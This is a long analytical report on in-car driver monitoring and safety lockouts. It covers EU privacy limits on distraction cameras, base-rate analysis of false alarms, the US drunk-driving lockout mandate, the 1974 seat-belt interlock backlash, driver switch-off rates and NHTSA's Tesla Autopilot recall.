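The system must work without biometric personal data about anyone in the vehicle. The Commission defines these more narrowly than the everyday meaning of "biometric", as data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. The system can measure the angle of the head and the direction of the eyes, which it needs to work out where the driver is looking, but it may not use them to identify the driver.

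Under the annex to the delegated regulation, the system may continuously record and retain only the data it needs to function, and must operate within a closed loop, in which the images are used only for the warning. The GSR is stricter, since it bans third-party access and requires immediate deletion. Its rules apply because the delegated regulation only supplements the GSR.

Deleting data can conflict with designing a good warning. The Commission allows manufacturers to adapt the warning to "previous events" and to the driver's behaviour, which could reduce needless beeping. Such a system must keep some record of earlier glances away, if only a count, and the law does not specify how much it may keep or for how long. AI products that must recognise a user in distress raise a similar question about record-keeping.

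*Datenschützer geben Entwarnung bei Kameras im Auto* (Knauth, 2026) reports that when the requirement took effect in July 2026, critics on social media complained that Big Brother was now riding along. But a spokesperson for Germany's federal data protection commissioner told dpa that the limits on sharing and keeping data satisfied data-protection requirements "to that extent". The office was judging the text of the law, not how any particular car behaves.

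The French data protection authority, CNIL, has taken a similar position on cameras in trucks, where the driver's employer may want the footage. According to the haulage federation FNTR (2025), CNIL said the law does not prohibit a camera that focuses on the driver's eyes to detect drowsiness. CNIL was much firmer about cameras that can film the bunk in the cab. It considered the important question to be whether the device captures data.

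### Whether the loop stays closed in a connected car

The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the promise can be kept in a car with an internet connection. In Salisbury's *Your new car is legally required to spy on you* (2026), Miguel Fornés, a security manager at Incogni, argues that remote software updates and online services give attackers a way in. He points to a flaw found in 2022 in SiriusXM's connected-vehicle service, which let an attacker unlock, start and locate certain Honda, Nissan, Infiniti and Acura models using only the identification number visible on the car. Fornés argues that reaching the camera would not be much harder.

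Incogni sells data-removal services, so it benefits from this kind of worry. The SiriusXM flaw is good evidence that outsiders can reach a car through a company's servers, but extending that to the camera is an inference. Immediate deletion would also limit the damage, because an intruder could only capture images as they came in. The risk of a faulty or malicious update is harder to address, since an update could change the software that does the deleting.

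A carmaker could also use the camera for other purposes without any attack. The ban on identification applies to the distraction warning system, and the annex does not extend it to other functions that use the same camera. If a manufacturer used the camera to recognise the owner and adjust the seat, for example, general data-protection law would apply, but the ban would not.

CNIL staff raised the issue of shared cameras at a meeting with carmakers, insurers and transport companies in April 2025. CNIL's *Compte rendu du premier atelier de travail sur les caméras embarquées* (2025) notes that one device can serve both a legal safety requirement and entirely different purposes. The staff proposed that the group set aside the legally required uses and concentrate on the rest. One manufacturer at the meeting was considering new uses for cameras already on its vehicles, such as reversing cameras.

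CNIL's *Compte rendu du quatrième atelier de travail sur les caméras embarquées* (2025) summarises a later meeting at which carmakers described how they handle footage from vehicle cameras in general. They store or transmit images only for some purposes, and one manufacturer said it collected data only after specific trigger events, in campaigns limited in time and number of vehicles. Manufacturers testing software to blur faces and number plates said they could not run it inside the vehicle, partly because of cost. If so, any footage they collected would leave the car unblurred. Collecting the distraction warning's own data in this way would be unlawful, but these practices show that carmakers already have the equipment and the commercial interest to do it.

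French drivers' and privacy groups emphasized that interest in July 2025. In CNIL's *Réunion avec les acteurs de la société civile du 8 juillet 2025* (2025), the drivers' association LDC warned that manufacturers could profit from collecting and reselling images, and that owners who refuse some uses of their data risk losing functions at the next update. LDC wanted transmission to be off by default. The privacy association PURR said that people had lost trust after so many abuses, and that remote updates made it hard to know where data go.

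When several people drive the same car, a manufacturer that keeps location records may create a privacy risk. In a consultation summary by CNIL (2026), one contributor warned that a company might send a record of one person's daily trips to a different driver. The distraction warning should avoid this problem because it doesn't identify drivers or keep a history.

An owner cannot easily confirm that, however, and the approval process offers limited help. The technical service must make sure that the system meets all the technical requirements, including those on privacy. But the Commission's test procedure covers only the driver's looks and the system's warnings, and does not check what data leave the car. The list of documents that manufacturers must supply does not include a description of where the images go.

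## False alarms, and why a lockout can afford fewer than a warning

The EU's drowsiness test sets no limit on false alarms, and even if a system does well in such a trial, most of its alarms on the road can still be false when the condition it looks for is rare. A false alarm briefly irritates an alert driver if the system only beeps, but the driver may miss a shift or a hospital appointment if it stops the car from starting. American law has twice called for a lockout in every new car, for unfastened seat belts in 1973 and for impaired drivers in 2021. Congress abolished the first after little more than a year, and the second still has no technical rule.

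### Why rare conditions produce more false alarms

How far a driver can trust an alert depends partly on the system's sensitivity and partly on its false-alarm rate, which is the share of cases without the condition in which it responds anyway. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition is present. The formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

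Many alerts can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. The rate is the share of cases without the condition that trigger an alert. When the condition is rare, nearly all cases lack it, so even a small share of them can outnumber the true alerts.

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% were used for distraction, drowsiness and drunk driving, which are not equally common. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino cite a large study of everyday driving that found visible distraction in nearly 52% of sampled segments and visible drowsiness in less than 2%. For drunk driving, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, cites estimates of 227 billion car trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving. That is about one trip in 1,800.

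| Condition | Cases per 100,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | 52,000 | 46,800 | 2,400 | 95% |
| Drowsiness | 2,000 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| Drunk driving | 56 | 50 | 4,997 | 1% |

The same detector's alarms are correct 19 times in 20 for distraction but once in 100 for drunk driving, because drunk drivers are much rarer. This calculation also applies to false refusals by an AI product, since most people who ask about poisons have no plan to use one.

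The distraction row overstates how often the European warning is correct, because the study's definition of distraction covers much more than long looks into the lap. If such looks occurred in only 2% of segments, the share of correct alerts would fall to 27%, the same as for drowsiness. The drunk-driving row combines estimates from different years, and one episode of drunk driving may include more than one trip. But even if drunk trips were twice as common, only 2% of the alerts would be correct.

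### How drivers judge the alerts they get

In September 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, surveyed Subaru owners about DriverFocus, a camera system that monitors drivers for distraction and drowsiness. Subaru helped design the survey and emailed 200,000 owners, of whom 3,475 (1.7%) completed it. Of those who replied, 69% were over 60.

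Among owners who used the system at least occasionally, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 28% had received ten or more. Of the drivers who had received any, 43% felt that most or all of their alerts came when they were not distracted, and only 5% felt that none did.

These answers do not measure the false-alarm rate, because drivers and engineers disagree about what counts as distraction. Asked what they were doing when an alert seemed wrong, 52% of drivers said changing lanes and 37% said looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino regard most of the alerts about secondary tasks, such as adjusting the radio, as correct. They also note that Subaru's system suppresses distraction alerts while the turn signal is on, so an alert during a lane change suggests the driver did not signal.

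Some alerts do look like errors. Of 595 drivers who said they had rarely or never been looking away when the system beeped, 31% had been shifting in their seat and 13% had been touching their face or head. Either movement can hide the eyes from the camera.

The answers about drowsiness are closer to what the formula predicts for a rare condition. About 36% of users had received a drowsiness alert in the previous month. Of these, 81% said they had at least once received one when they were not drowsy, and only 12% said they had received one when they were about to fall asleep. These percentages are of drivers, so they do not show what share of the alerts was false. Drivers are also imperfect judges of their own sleepiness.

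Despite all this, 70% of respondents wanted the system in their next car, although 44% found the alerts annoying. Among those who used it on most or all drives, 75% wanted it again, compared with 39% of those who used it less. So drivers can tolerate a lot of beeps they consider wrong if each one is only a minor nuisance and they believe the system helps. The survey is weaker evidence of how many drivers feel this way, because older people drive distracted less often and so probably get fewer alerts, and because the 98% of owners who did not complete it may have different views.

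Part of the annoyance comes from poor engineering. *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), by the British magazine What Car?, tested six new cars, each driven twice around a ten-mile route. On the first drive, the driver watched the road as much as possible. On the second, the driver deliberately looked at or leaned towards the touchscreen, and looked out of the side window and down into their lap, for up to five seconds at a time.

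| Car | False alerts on the attentive lap | Behaviour on the distracted lap | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda CX-80 | 0 | Alert after 3 seconds for the side window and lap | 5 |
| Lexus LBX | 0 | Alert after 4 seconds for the side window, touchscreen and lap | 4 |
| Kia EV3 | 0 | Alert after 3 seconds for the side and touchscreen; tiredness warning after a single yawn | 4 |
| Volvo EX30 | 0 | Alert after 3 seconds for the side window, touchscreen and lap | 3 |
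| MG HS | 2 | Alert after about 3 seconds for the touchscreen and lap, 2 seconds for the side | 2 |
| Leapmotor C10 | 3 | No alert for 3-second looks at the touchscreen or lap | 1 |

The Leapmotor beeped at a driver who was watching the road and stayed silent when the driver looked into their lap for three seconds. EU law allows that silence, because even its strictest limit is 3.5 seconds. Still, the two results show that a poor system can be both over-sensitive and slow. A better sensor and software can reduce both kinds of error.

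One attentive lap is too short to measure a false-alarm rate, since a car that beeps wrongly once every 50 miles would usually go ten miles without a mistake. The Lexus also gave repeated warnings until the test driver raised the seat so the camera could see their eyes. Still, four of the six cars had no false alerts on the attentive lap, which suggests that EU law could have set some limit on false alarms without keeping most manufacturers off the market.

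Manufacturers can also improve a warning after it goes on sale. In What Car?'s *Are your car's safety systems annoying*, Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which tests cars for Euro NCAP in Britain, says early lane-keeping systems were "too trigger-happy". Manufacturers toned them down over a few years because drivers complained, and he expects false alerts from driver monitors to disappear in the same way.

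Many professional drivers also support safety systems but find them irritating. In a survey of more than 500 truck drivers for the German Road Safety Council, 53% said frequent warnings, errors and interventions annoyed or distracted them, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). Trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems* reports that almost 80% considered the systems useful, but just under 37% had little or no trust in them. The survey covered driver-assistance systems in general, so it doesn't show how much of the irritation is due to driver monitoring.

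### How false alarms weaken a warning

A warning protects a driver only if the driver acts on it. If most earlier beeps were false alarms, a driver who hears another can reasonably assume that it is false too. Drivers then respond less to the warnings, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

*Unnecessary Alarms in Driving* (Kaß, 2019) used four driving-simulator experiments to study how this begins with forward-collision alarms, which warn drivers that they are about to hit something. Earlier field studies had found that about half of these alarms were unnecessary. In those cases, the software had worked as designed, but the drivers had reacted barely or not at all.

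Kaß traced this to a difference in how the system and the driver predict collisions. The system calculates the time to a collision from physical measurements, while the driver also considers what they and other road users intend to do. For example, a driver closing in on a slower car may see no danger because they already plan to overtake it.

In the simulator, drivers reacted moderately to unnecessary alarms at first, then less strongly as they experienced more of them. They rated these alarms lower than useful ones. But their opinion of the whole system did not fall, and Kaß concluded that the effects were not very serious overall.

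This is direct evidence that people respond less to unnecessary alarms. That may do no harm in itself, because braking for nothing is also risky, but they may also respond less to genuine alarms. A driver can usually check a collision alarm by looking at the road, but has little to check a drowsiness warning against except their own sense of how sleepy they are, so the cry-wolf effect is probably stronger for drowsiness warnings.

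False alarms can cancel out an improvement in sensitivity. Suppose one system detects 90% of drowsy episodes but has so many false alarms that drivers act on only 40% of its warnings. It gets a response in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of episodes. A second system detects only 70%, but drivers trust it and act on 80% of its warnings, so it gets a response in 56%. A law that sets a minimum for sensitivity alone would favour the first system.

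### The American lockout for impaired drivers

A lockout does not need the driver's cooperation, which is its great advantage over a warning. In the United States, Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 requires lockout technology in new cars. The technology may detect impairment from the driver's performance, a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit, or both.

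It must also work passively. NHTSA takes this to mean that the occupants don't have to do anything, which rules out a tube the driver blows into before every trip. Congress required the detection to be accurate but did not specify how accurate.

The final rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked the public for comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. Fix (2026) pointed out in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a critical column for Blaze Media, that the agency had still not formally proposed a rule by October 2026.

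NHTSA said in its February 2026 report that the delay was because it had found no commercially available technology that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. It warned that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year, by stopping sober drivers or failing to stop impaired ones. NHTSA knew of no technology whose makers claimed anything close to that accuracy.

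NHTSA's estimate looks low, though the agency does not show its calculation. Once every car has the system, a 0.1% error rate over 227 billion trips a year would produce 227 million errors, or about 620,000 a day. If the system were wrong on 0.1% of both drunk and sober trips, it would miss about 127,000 drunk trips a year and wrongly block almost 227 million sober ones, so only 36% of its blocks would be correct.

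Carmakers have made a similar argument using a lower error rate. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, told regulators in 2024 that a false positive on one trip in 10,000 could prevent thousands of unimpaired people from driving each day. The Associated Press quoted the statement in a February 2026 story carried by Carrier Management. Based on NHTSA's trip figures, that rate would produce about 62,000 false positives a day.

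The same rate sounds much less alarming to an individual driver. Someone who makes three trips a day would be wrongly locked out about once every nine years, or about once a year at NHTSA's 99.9%. But these averages assume that errors fall evenly on all drivers. A system that judges impairment from the eyes might repeatedly block someone with an unusual eye condition while never blocking others.

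Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, replies that the technology already exists and that the industry has failed to deploy it. In its fact sheet *HALT Drunk Driving Law*, MADD says that carmakers received the design for a breath-based sensor in 2025, and that the supplier Smart Eye has announced that its alcohol detection will be in two Japanese models in 2028. MADD estimates that the breath sensor will initially cost $150 to $200 per car, and that a software upgrade to an existing driver monitor could cost less than $10.

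This shows that suppliers can build a device that detects alcohol, but not how often it would stop a sober driver. MADD's fact sheet gives no error rate for any of the systems it lists. MADD promises a normal driving experience for everyone except those trying to drive drunk, which would require a false-alarm rate of practically zero.

MADD's stronger argument is that more people will die if the technology is delayed. It cites an IIHS estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year once it is in every car. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost five relatives when a drunk driver hit their car in 2019, told the Associated Press that when manufacturers ask for more time, she hears that more people need to die first.

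In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against a proposal to defund the law. Thomas Massie, the Kentucky Republican behind the proposal, gave the example of a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet. Her car then classifies her as impaired and shuts down. This is a fair objection to a system that infers impairment from driving, but a sensor that measures alcohol would not react to a swerve.

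The example also shows that the timing of a lockout matters. NHTSA thinks that preventing a car from moving off is likely to be effective, but that stopping one in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences. A false alarm that stops a car on the motorway could kill the driver, rather than just making them late as it would in the driveway.

Even if a manufacturer achieved a very low false-alarm rate, proving it would be difficult. American law requires a test objective enough for manufacturers to know in advance whether a vehicle will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates the breath of a person who has been drinking, which could make tests of sensitivity repeatable. But showing that false alarms are rare takes far more trials. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent sober trials without a false alarm,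 whereas the EU's drowsiness trial needs only ten people.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

NHTSA has required a lockout before. In the early 1970s, few drivers wore seat belts, so the agency wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with airbags. It let manufacturers instead fit a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if a front-seat occupant was unbelted. Drivers soon learned to silence the buzzer by knotting the belt or leaving it fastened behind them.

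NHTSA then required an ignition interlock, starting in August 1973, on all 1974-model cars without automatic protection. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the engine would start only if the people in the front seats had fastened their belts or pulled them out more than four inches. They had to sit down first, so they could not get around the system by leaving the belts fastened.

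At first, the interlock increased belt use more than any earlier reminder had. A study in and around six cities found that 59% of drivers in cars with interlocks wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models with only a buzzer. NHTSA's count in 19 cities found 67% compared with 28%. These gains shrank as drivers disconnected the system or found ways around it.

The Transportation Research Board could find only one study that NHTSA had funded beforehand on how drivers would react, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock, about 50% with a buzzer alone and 23% with neither. NHTSA went ahead with the interlock even though it had added little to the buzzer's effect and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

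The public objected strongly. The belts were clumsy, the sensors that detected occupants were unreliable, and drivers could not idle the engine without buckling up. In 1974, Time reported that the House had voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement after members received a lot of angry mail. That October, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounds for more than eight seconds.

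False alarms from the seat sensors contributed to this failure, but they can't have been the main cause. Most drivers at the time did not wear belts, so most of the interlock's blocks were correct. If 72% of drivers would otherwise have driven off unbelted, about 98% of blocks would be correct even with the hypothetical detector's 5% false-alarm rate. People objected to being stopped for something that they did not consider wrong and that no state then prohibited.

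To be acceptable, a lockout therefore needs both a low false-alarm rate and public agreement that the behaviour justifies it. Section 24220 has an advantage here because drunk driving is already a crime. Few people will complain to Congress when a car correctly identifies a driver as drunk, and complaints are more likely to come from sober drivers.

The backlash also ruled out longer reminders, a milder measure that might have worked. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a reminder of four to eight seconds, then tested it on rental cars in Phoenix. Lap and shoulder belt use was 13.1% with the reminder and 12.8% without it, an insignificant difference. The Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for the eight-second limit.

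Ford later introduced a more persistent reminder, the BeltMinder, on some 2000-model cars. It chimes for six seconds, pauses for 30 and repeats this for up to five minutes. In an early study in Oklahoma, 76% of drivers with the system wore belts, compared with 71% in similar Fords without it. The Transportation Research Board calculated that the same gain nationwide would save at least 1,250 lives a year. The BeltMinder raised belt use by much less than the interlock had at first, but drivers accepted it, and other manufacturers planned similar systems.

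Congress relaxed its prohibition in 2012, allowing NHTSA to require longer reminders and to accept interlocks as one way for manufacturers to meet safety requirements, as The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* explains. NHTSA did not adopt a stronger reminder rule until January 2025. It estimated that the rule would prevent 50 deaths and more than 500 injuries a year, according to the campaign group Kids and Car Safety. The front-seat requirements were due to apply from September 2026, but NHTSA postponed the compliance dates in April 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026).

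### Weighing false alarms against misses

These cases suggest that the harsher the action a safeguard takes, the lower its false-alarm rate must be. This also applies to actions between a beep and a lockout, such as steering or braking. One driver told the consumer group Which? that it was "terrifying" to feel the wheel suddenly spin when her car corrected her steering unnecessarily. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing its automatic emergency braking requirement from 2029 to 2031, partly to let manufacturers make the systems reliable enough for drivers to trust. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, also quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary and said it puts road users in danger.

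That objection points to what the rule leaves out. A miss also has a cost, and the more harm a lockout can prevent, the more false alarms it can justify. A lockout does more good than harm if:

correct blocks × harm prevented by each > false blocks × harm caused by each

According to NHTSA, 12,429 people died in 2023 in American crashes in which at least one driver was over the alcohol limit. It estimates the social cost of deaths in alcohol-related crashes that year at about $165 billion. Dividing this by 127 million episodes of impaired driving gives a rough average of $1,300 per episode. The table shows how much a false block could cost a sober driver, on average, before the harm outweighed the benefit.

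| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Share of blocks that are correct | False blocks a year | Break-even cost of a false block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1% | 11 billion | $13 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 36% | 227 million | $730 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 83% | 23 million | $6,500 |

The first system would be useless as a lockout, because being unable to drive usually costs a person more than $13. On these numbers, the second could be worth having even though nearly two-thirds of its blocks would be wrong, because a sober driver who is stuck for half an hour normally loses much less than $730. NHTSA and the carmakers consider this 99.9% system inadequate, but they count its errors without weighing them against the deaths it would prevent. Including injuries, which the calculation leaves out, would strengthen the case for it.

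However, it assumes that every car has the system, that every correct block prevents the trip and that nobody disconnects the device. The history of the interlock makes the last assumption very doubtful. The Transportation Research Board pointed out that a technology may have no effect, however many lives it could have saved, if motorists disable it or defeat it through political action. So besides wasting one driver's time, a false block makes it more likely that the public will lose the safeguard altogether.

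That loss can be large. A commentator for The Detroit Bureau suggested that abandoning the interlock led to about 175,000 unnecessary deaths over 35 years, or 5,000 a year, which is probably far too high. NHTSA estimated in 2002 that each percentage point of belt use saved 250 lives a year, so to save 5,000 a year, the interlock would have had to keep belt use 20 points higher for the whole period. Drivers were already disconnecting it in the 1970s, and state laws later raised belt use to 75% without it. But even a tenth of the commentator's figure would be 17,500 deaths.

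Regulators can reduce the harm from false blocks without waiting for a better sensor. Section 24220 allows a system to limit the car's operation instead of preventing it, so the system could restrict the car's speed when a reading of the driver is inconclusive. A system could also let the driver take a second test, although this helps only if the cause of the first error is gone.

The other option is to use lockouts only where the condition is common. Many states already require people convicted of drunk driving to have a breath-activated interlock, and NHTSA considers these devices proven to work for that group. If these drivers would otherwise drive drunk on one in 50 trips, a system with 99.9% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be correct 95% of the time when it blocked a trip, compared with 36% among all drivers.

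## How drivers switch off, cheat and adapt

Sensitivity and false-alarm rates describe how a driver-monitoring system performs while it is running, but the protection it provides also depends on how drivers respond to it. They can switch it off, as the law allows, defeat the sensor, or change their behaviour just enough to avoid warnings. Switching it off is probably the least harmful of these, because the driver knows the system is off and it comes back on the next time the car starts.

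### What each rule lets drivers switch off

The drowsiness rules forbid an off switch for the system itself, but manufacturers may let drivers mute the warnings. The distraction rules require manufacturers to provide an off switch and let them choose whether it mutes the warnings, shuts down the system or offers both options.

| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Can the driver shut down the system? | No | If the manufacturer chooses |
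| Must the car have some kind of off switch? | No | Yes |
| Effort needed to turn it back on | No more actions than turning it off | No limit |
| When it returns | At each start, with a possible exception for short stops | At each start |

A carmaker could sell a car with a drowsiness warning that nobody can silence, but every new car must have a way to silence the distraction warning. This makes sense because distraction alerts are far more common and unwanted ones are more likely to annoy drivers.

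The European Commission weakens the ban on shutting down the drowsiness system by also requiring the system to deactivate itself in situations that the manufacturer defines in advance. One of its examples is a driver muting the warnings, so the monitoring can stop as soon as the driver mutes them. A monitor that kept running silently would be useful only if other systems used its estimate of the driver's state. Teoh and Cicchino suggest that a car could make its collision-prevention system more sensitive when the driver is drowsy or distracted.

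A drowsiness warning that the driver has switched off comes back on at each start, but the manufacturer can add a condition, such as the driver's door having opened since the car was switched off. The warning can then stay off after a quick restart at a level crossing. Intelligent speed assistance, emergency braking and emergency lane-keeping also come back on at each start by default, as Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars?* explains.

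### Whether the warning should always come back

The main argument for the reset is that it limits each decision to one trip. A driver who silences the warning on a winding road gets it back for the motorway the next day, without having to remember to turn it on. The reset also protects people who did not make the choice, such as a partner who shares the car or someone who buys it second-hand.

Starting automatically probably keeps usage of these systems high as well. The German motoring club ADAC assumed for this reason that drivers would leave them on 95% of the time, but its forecast, *Analyse der Unfallvermeidungspotentials von In-Cabin Sensing Systemen* (2022), gives no measured rate to support that number.

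However, the reset treats drivers who have a good reason to turn the warning off the same as those who are merely impatient. A driver whose glasses prevent the camera from reading their eyes must turn the warning off on every trip for as long as they own the car. They may start doing so without thinking, even on a day when the warning would have worked. If the switch is in a touchscreen menu and the driver remembers it only when the beeping starts, they have to look away from the road to turn off the distraction warning.

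As a compromise, Subaru's American system normally starts with the car but switches itself off when it recognises a driver who has turned monitoring off in a registered profile. People who share a car can then each keep the setting they prefer. EU law does not allow this for the distraction warning, which must come back on at each start, whoever is driving.

Manufacturers can also influence usage by making systems easier or harder to switch off. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, found that drivers were more likely to leave lane systems on if the control was in a settings menu than if it was a button. The EU rules for the two driver monitors don't specify how easy switching off must be. A menu that works only while the car is parked would discourage drivers from switching the system off on impulse, without creating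 a new distraction, but a driver whose system was faulty would have to listen to false alarms until they could stop.

The reset is easy to defend for a system with few false alarms, because few drivers will want to turn the system off and the rest lose nothing. It is much harder to defend for a car like the Leapmotor in What Car?'s test, which beeped three times at an attentive driver in ten miles. Removing the off switch would be worse still. Teoh and Cicchino think manufacturers can add driver monitoring to more cars without provoking a backlash, especially if drivers can turn it off, and the history of the seat-belt interlock supports their view.

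### How many drivers use the switch

Few Subaru owners in the IIHS survey had turned the monitoring off permanently. Of the 2,990 who had set up a profile, 89% had it on, 4% had it off and 6% were unsure. Among all respondents, 87% drove with it on during most or all trips, and 5% never did.

The survey also asked owners who had turned it off in their profile why they did so, and 133 gave a reason, some more than one.

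| Reason for turning DriverFocus off | Share of the 133 owners |
|---|---|
| Alerts came too often | 41% |
| The system was irritating | 40% |
| It drew attention away from driving | 21% |
| Trouble with glasses | 9% |
| Worries about privacy | 8% |
| Driver felt safe or experienced enough without it | 8% |

Only about 11 people gave privacy as a reason, although it dominated the headlines when the European mandate took effect. The survey can't show how many people avoided buying the car because of the camera, but the number of alerts mattered much more to owners than privacy did.

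Which? surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,561 British car owners in January 2025, and 32% said they had turned off attention or drowsiness monitoring, compared with 4% in Subaru's survey. The gap is partly due to the questions, since a driver who turned the system off only once counts towards the British figure but not Subaru's. Subaru's respondents were also mostly older.

Speed assistance is less popular than driver monitoring. In the Which? survey, 46% of those who had it turned it off at least some of the time, most of them because they felt they did not need it. *Choosing a new vehicle*, from the British road-safety charity Brake, reports that only 10.9% have ever switched it off, but its sample may include drivers whose cars do not have it.

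Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Cox and colleagues avoided both problems by sending observers to ten dealerships around Washington, DC, to check the settings of cars that customers had brought in for service. They looked only at systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so each reading reflected either the driver's choice or the setting the car came with.

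| System | Cars or drivers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | US cars at dealerships | On when checked | 93% |
| Lane warning or prevention | US cars at dealerships | On when checked | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | US cars at dealerships | On when checked | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | US cars at dealerships | On when checked | 14% |
| Speed assistance | British users | Turned off at least sometimes | 46% |
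| Speed assistance | German truck drivers | Not in regular use | 16% |

The large difference between drivers' use of visual and audible speed warnings suggests that few people will choose an audible warning if the decision is left to them, which is the best argument for the EU's default. Some of the 86% who did not use the sound may not have known that the option existed, so the figure does not show how many rejected it.

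The lane systems show that usage can improve. The same institute found them on in 51% of cars in 2016 and 87% in 2023. The two studies covered different manufacturers, so the sample may explain part of the increase. Cox and colleagues attribute the increase to better design, because more of the newer systems steer the car back into its lane instead of only warning the driver. Teoh and Cicchino add that many manufacturers replaced the beep with a vibration. They suggest that a driver monitor could do the same, vibrating at first and adding sound only if the driver keeps looking away.

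Professional drivers switch systems off too. In the German truck survey, 59% disabled assistance systems at least some of the time and 19% did so frequently, according to Trans.info. Lane-keeping was the least popular system, and 56% did not use it regularly. Only 5% switched off emergency braking. A lack of training may explain some of this, as 32% of the drivers had received no instruction in the systems and colleagues had only informally briefed another 45%. The published results do not give a separate rate for driver monitoring.

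None of these figures measures precisely how often drivers turn a system off. Someone who does so "some of the time" may do it once a year or every morning. If the 32% of British drivers who had turned off attention monitoring did so on every trip, the system would be active on 68% of trips, but if they did so on one trip in ten, it would be active on about 97%.

### Autopilot and the steering wheel

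A driver who defeats the sensor leaves the system running on false information. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented example of a system whose monitor drivers could satisfy without paying attention. It combines cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over.

Tesla's software checked drivers' attention mainly through the steering wheel, on the assumption that a driver holding it was also paying attention. AgriNews (2023) reported that some drivers found the check easy to fool. Fooling it means giving the sensor the same signal an attentive driver would. A driver could also pass the check without cheating, by holding the wheel while thinking about something else.

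NHTSA investigated Autopilot after a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla drove under a truck crossing its path, but closed the case without a recall. In August 2021 it opened another investigation, starting with 11 incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot encountered stationary emergency vehicles. Investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use.

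NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) excluded 377 Tesla crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

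| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit the side of a turning truck that an attentive driver would have seen in time.

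These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. The monitor had worked as designed, but the criteria measured the wrong thing. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak monitoring with a system that had few limits on its use.

The design also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. Competing systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. In another 55 crashes from the detailed analysis, drivers seem to have cancelled Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on. Most of these cars crashed within five seconds.

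This evidence shows how attention failed in particular crashes, but not how often Autopilot crashes. Tesla received data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. The investigators also looked only at crashes, so they did not see trips where the driver was watching the road and braked in time.

### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

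On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, covering every model it had made with Autopilot. The company accepted that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". This matters for any law on built-in safeguards because the recall treated foreseeable misuse as a defect in the product, even though Tesla could have argued that careless drivers were to blame.

Tesla sent the remedy as a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The update made the visual alerts more prominent and added checks when the driver turned Autosteer on. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Autosteer would also disengage if the driver ignored the warnings, and that Tesla would suspend Autopilot for a week after significant improper use. The suspension added a temporary lockout to the warnings, but a mild one, since the owner could still drive the car normally.

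Within months, NHTSA doubted that this was enough. In April 2024, it closed the original investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes, of the kinds the agency had investigated, in cars with the update. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

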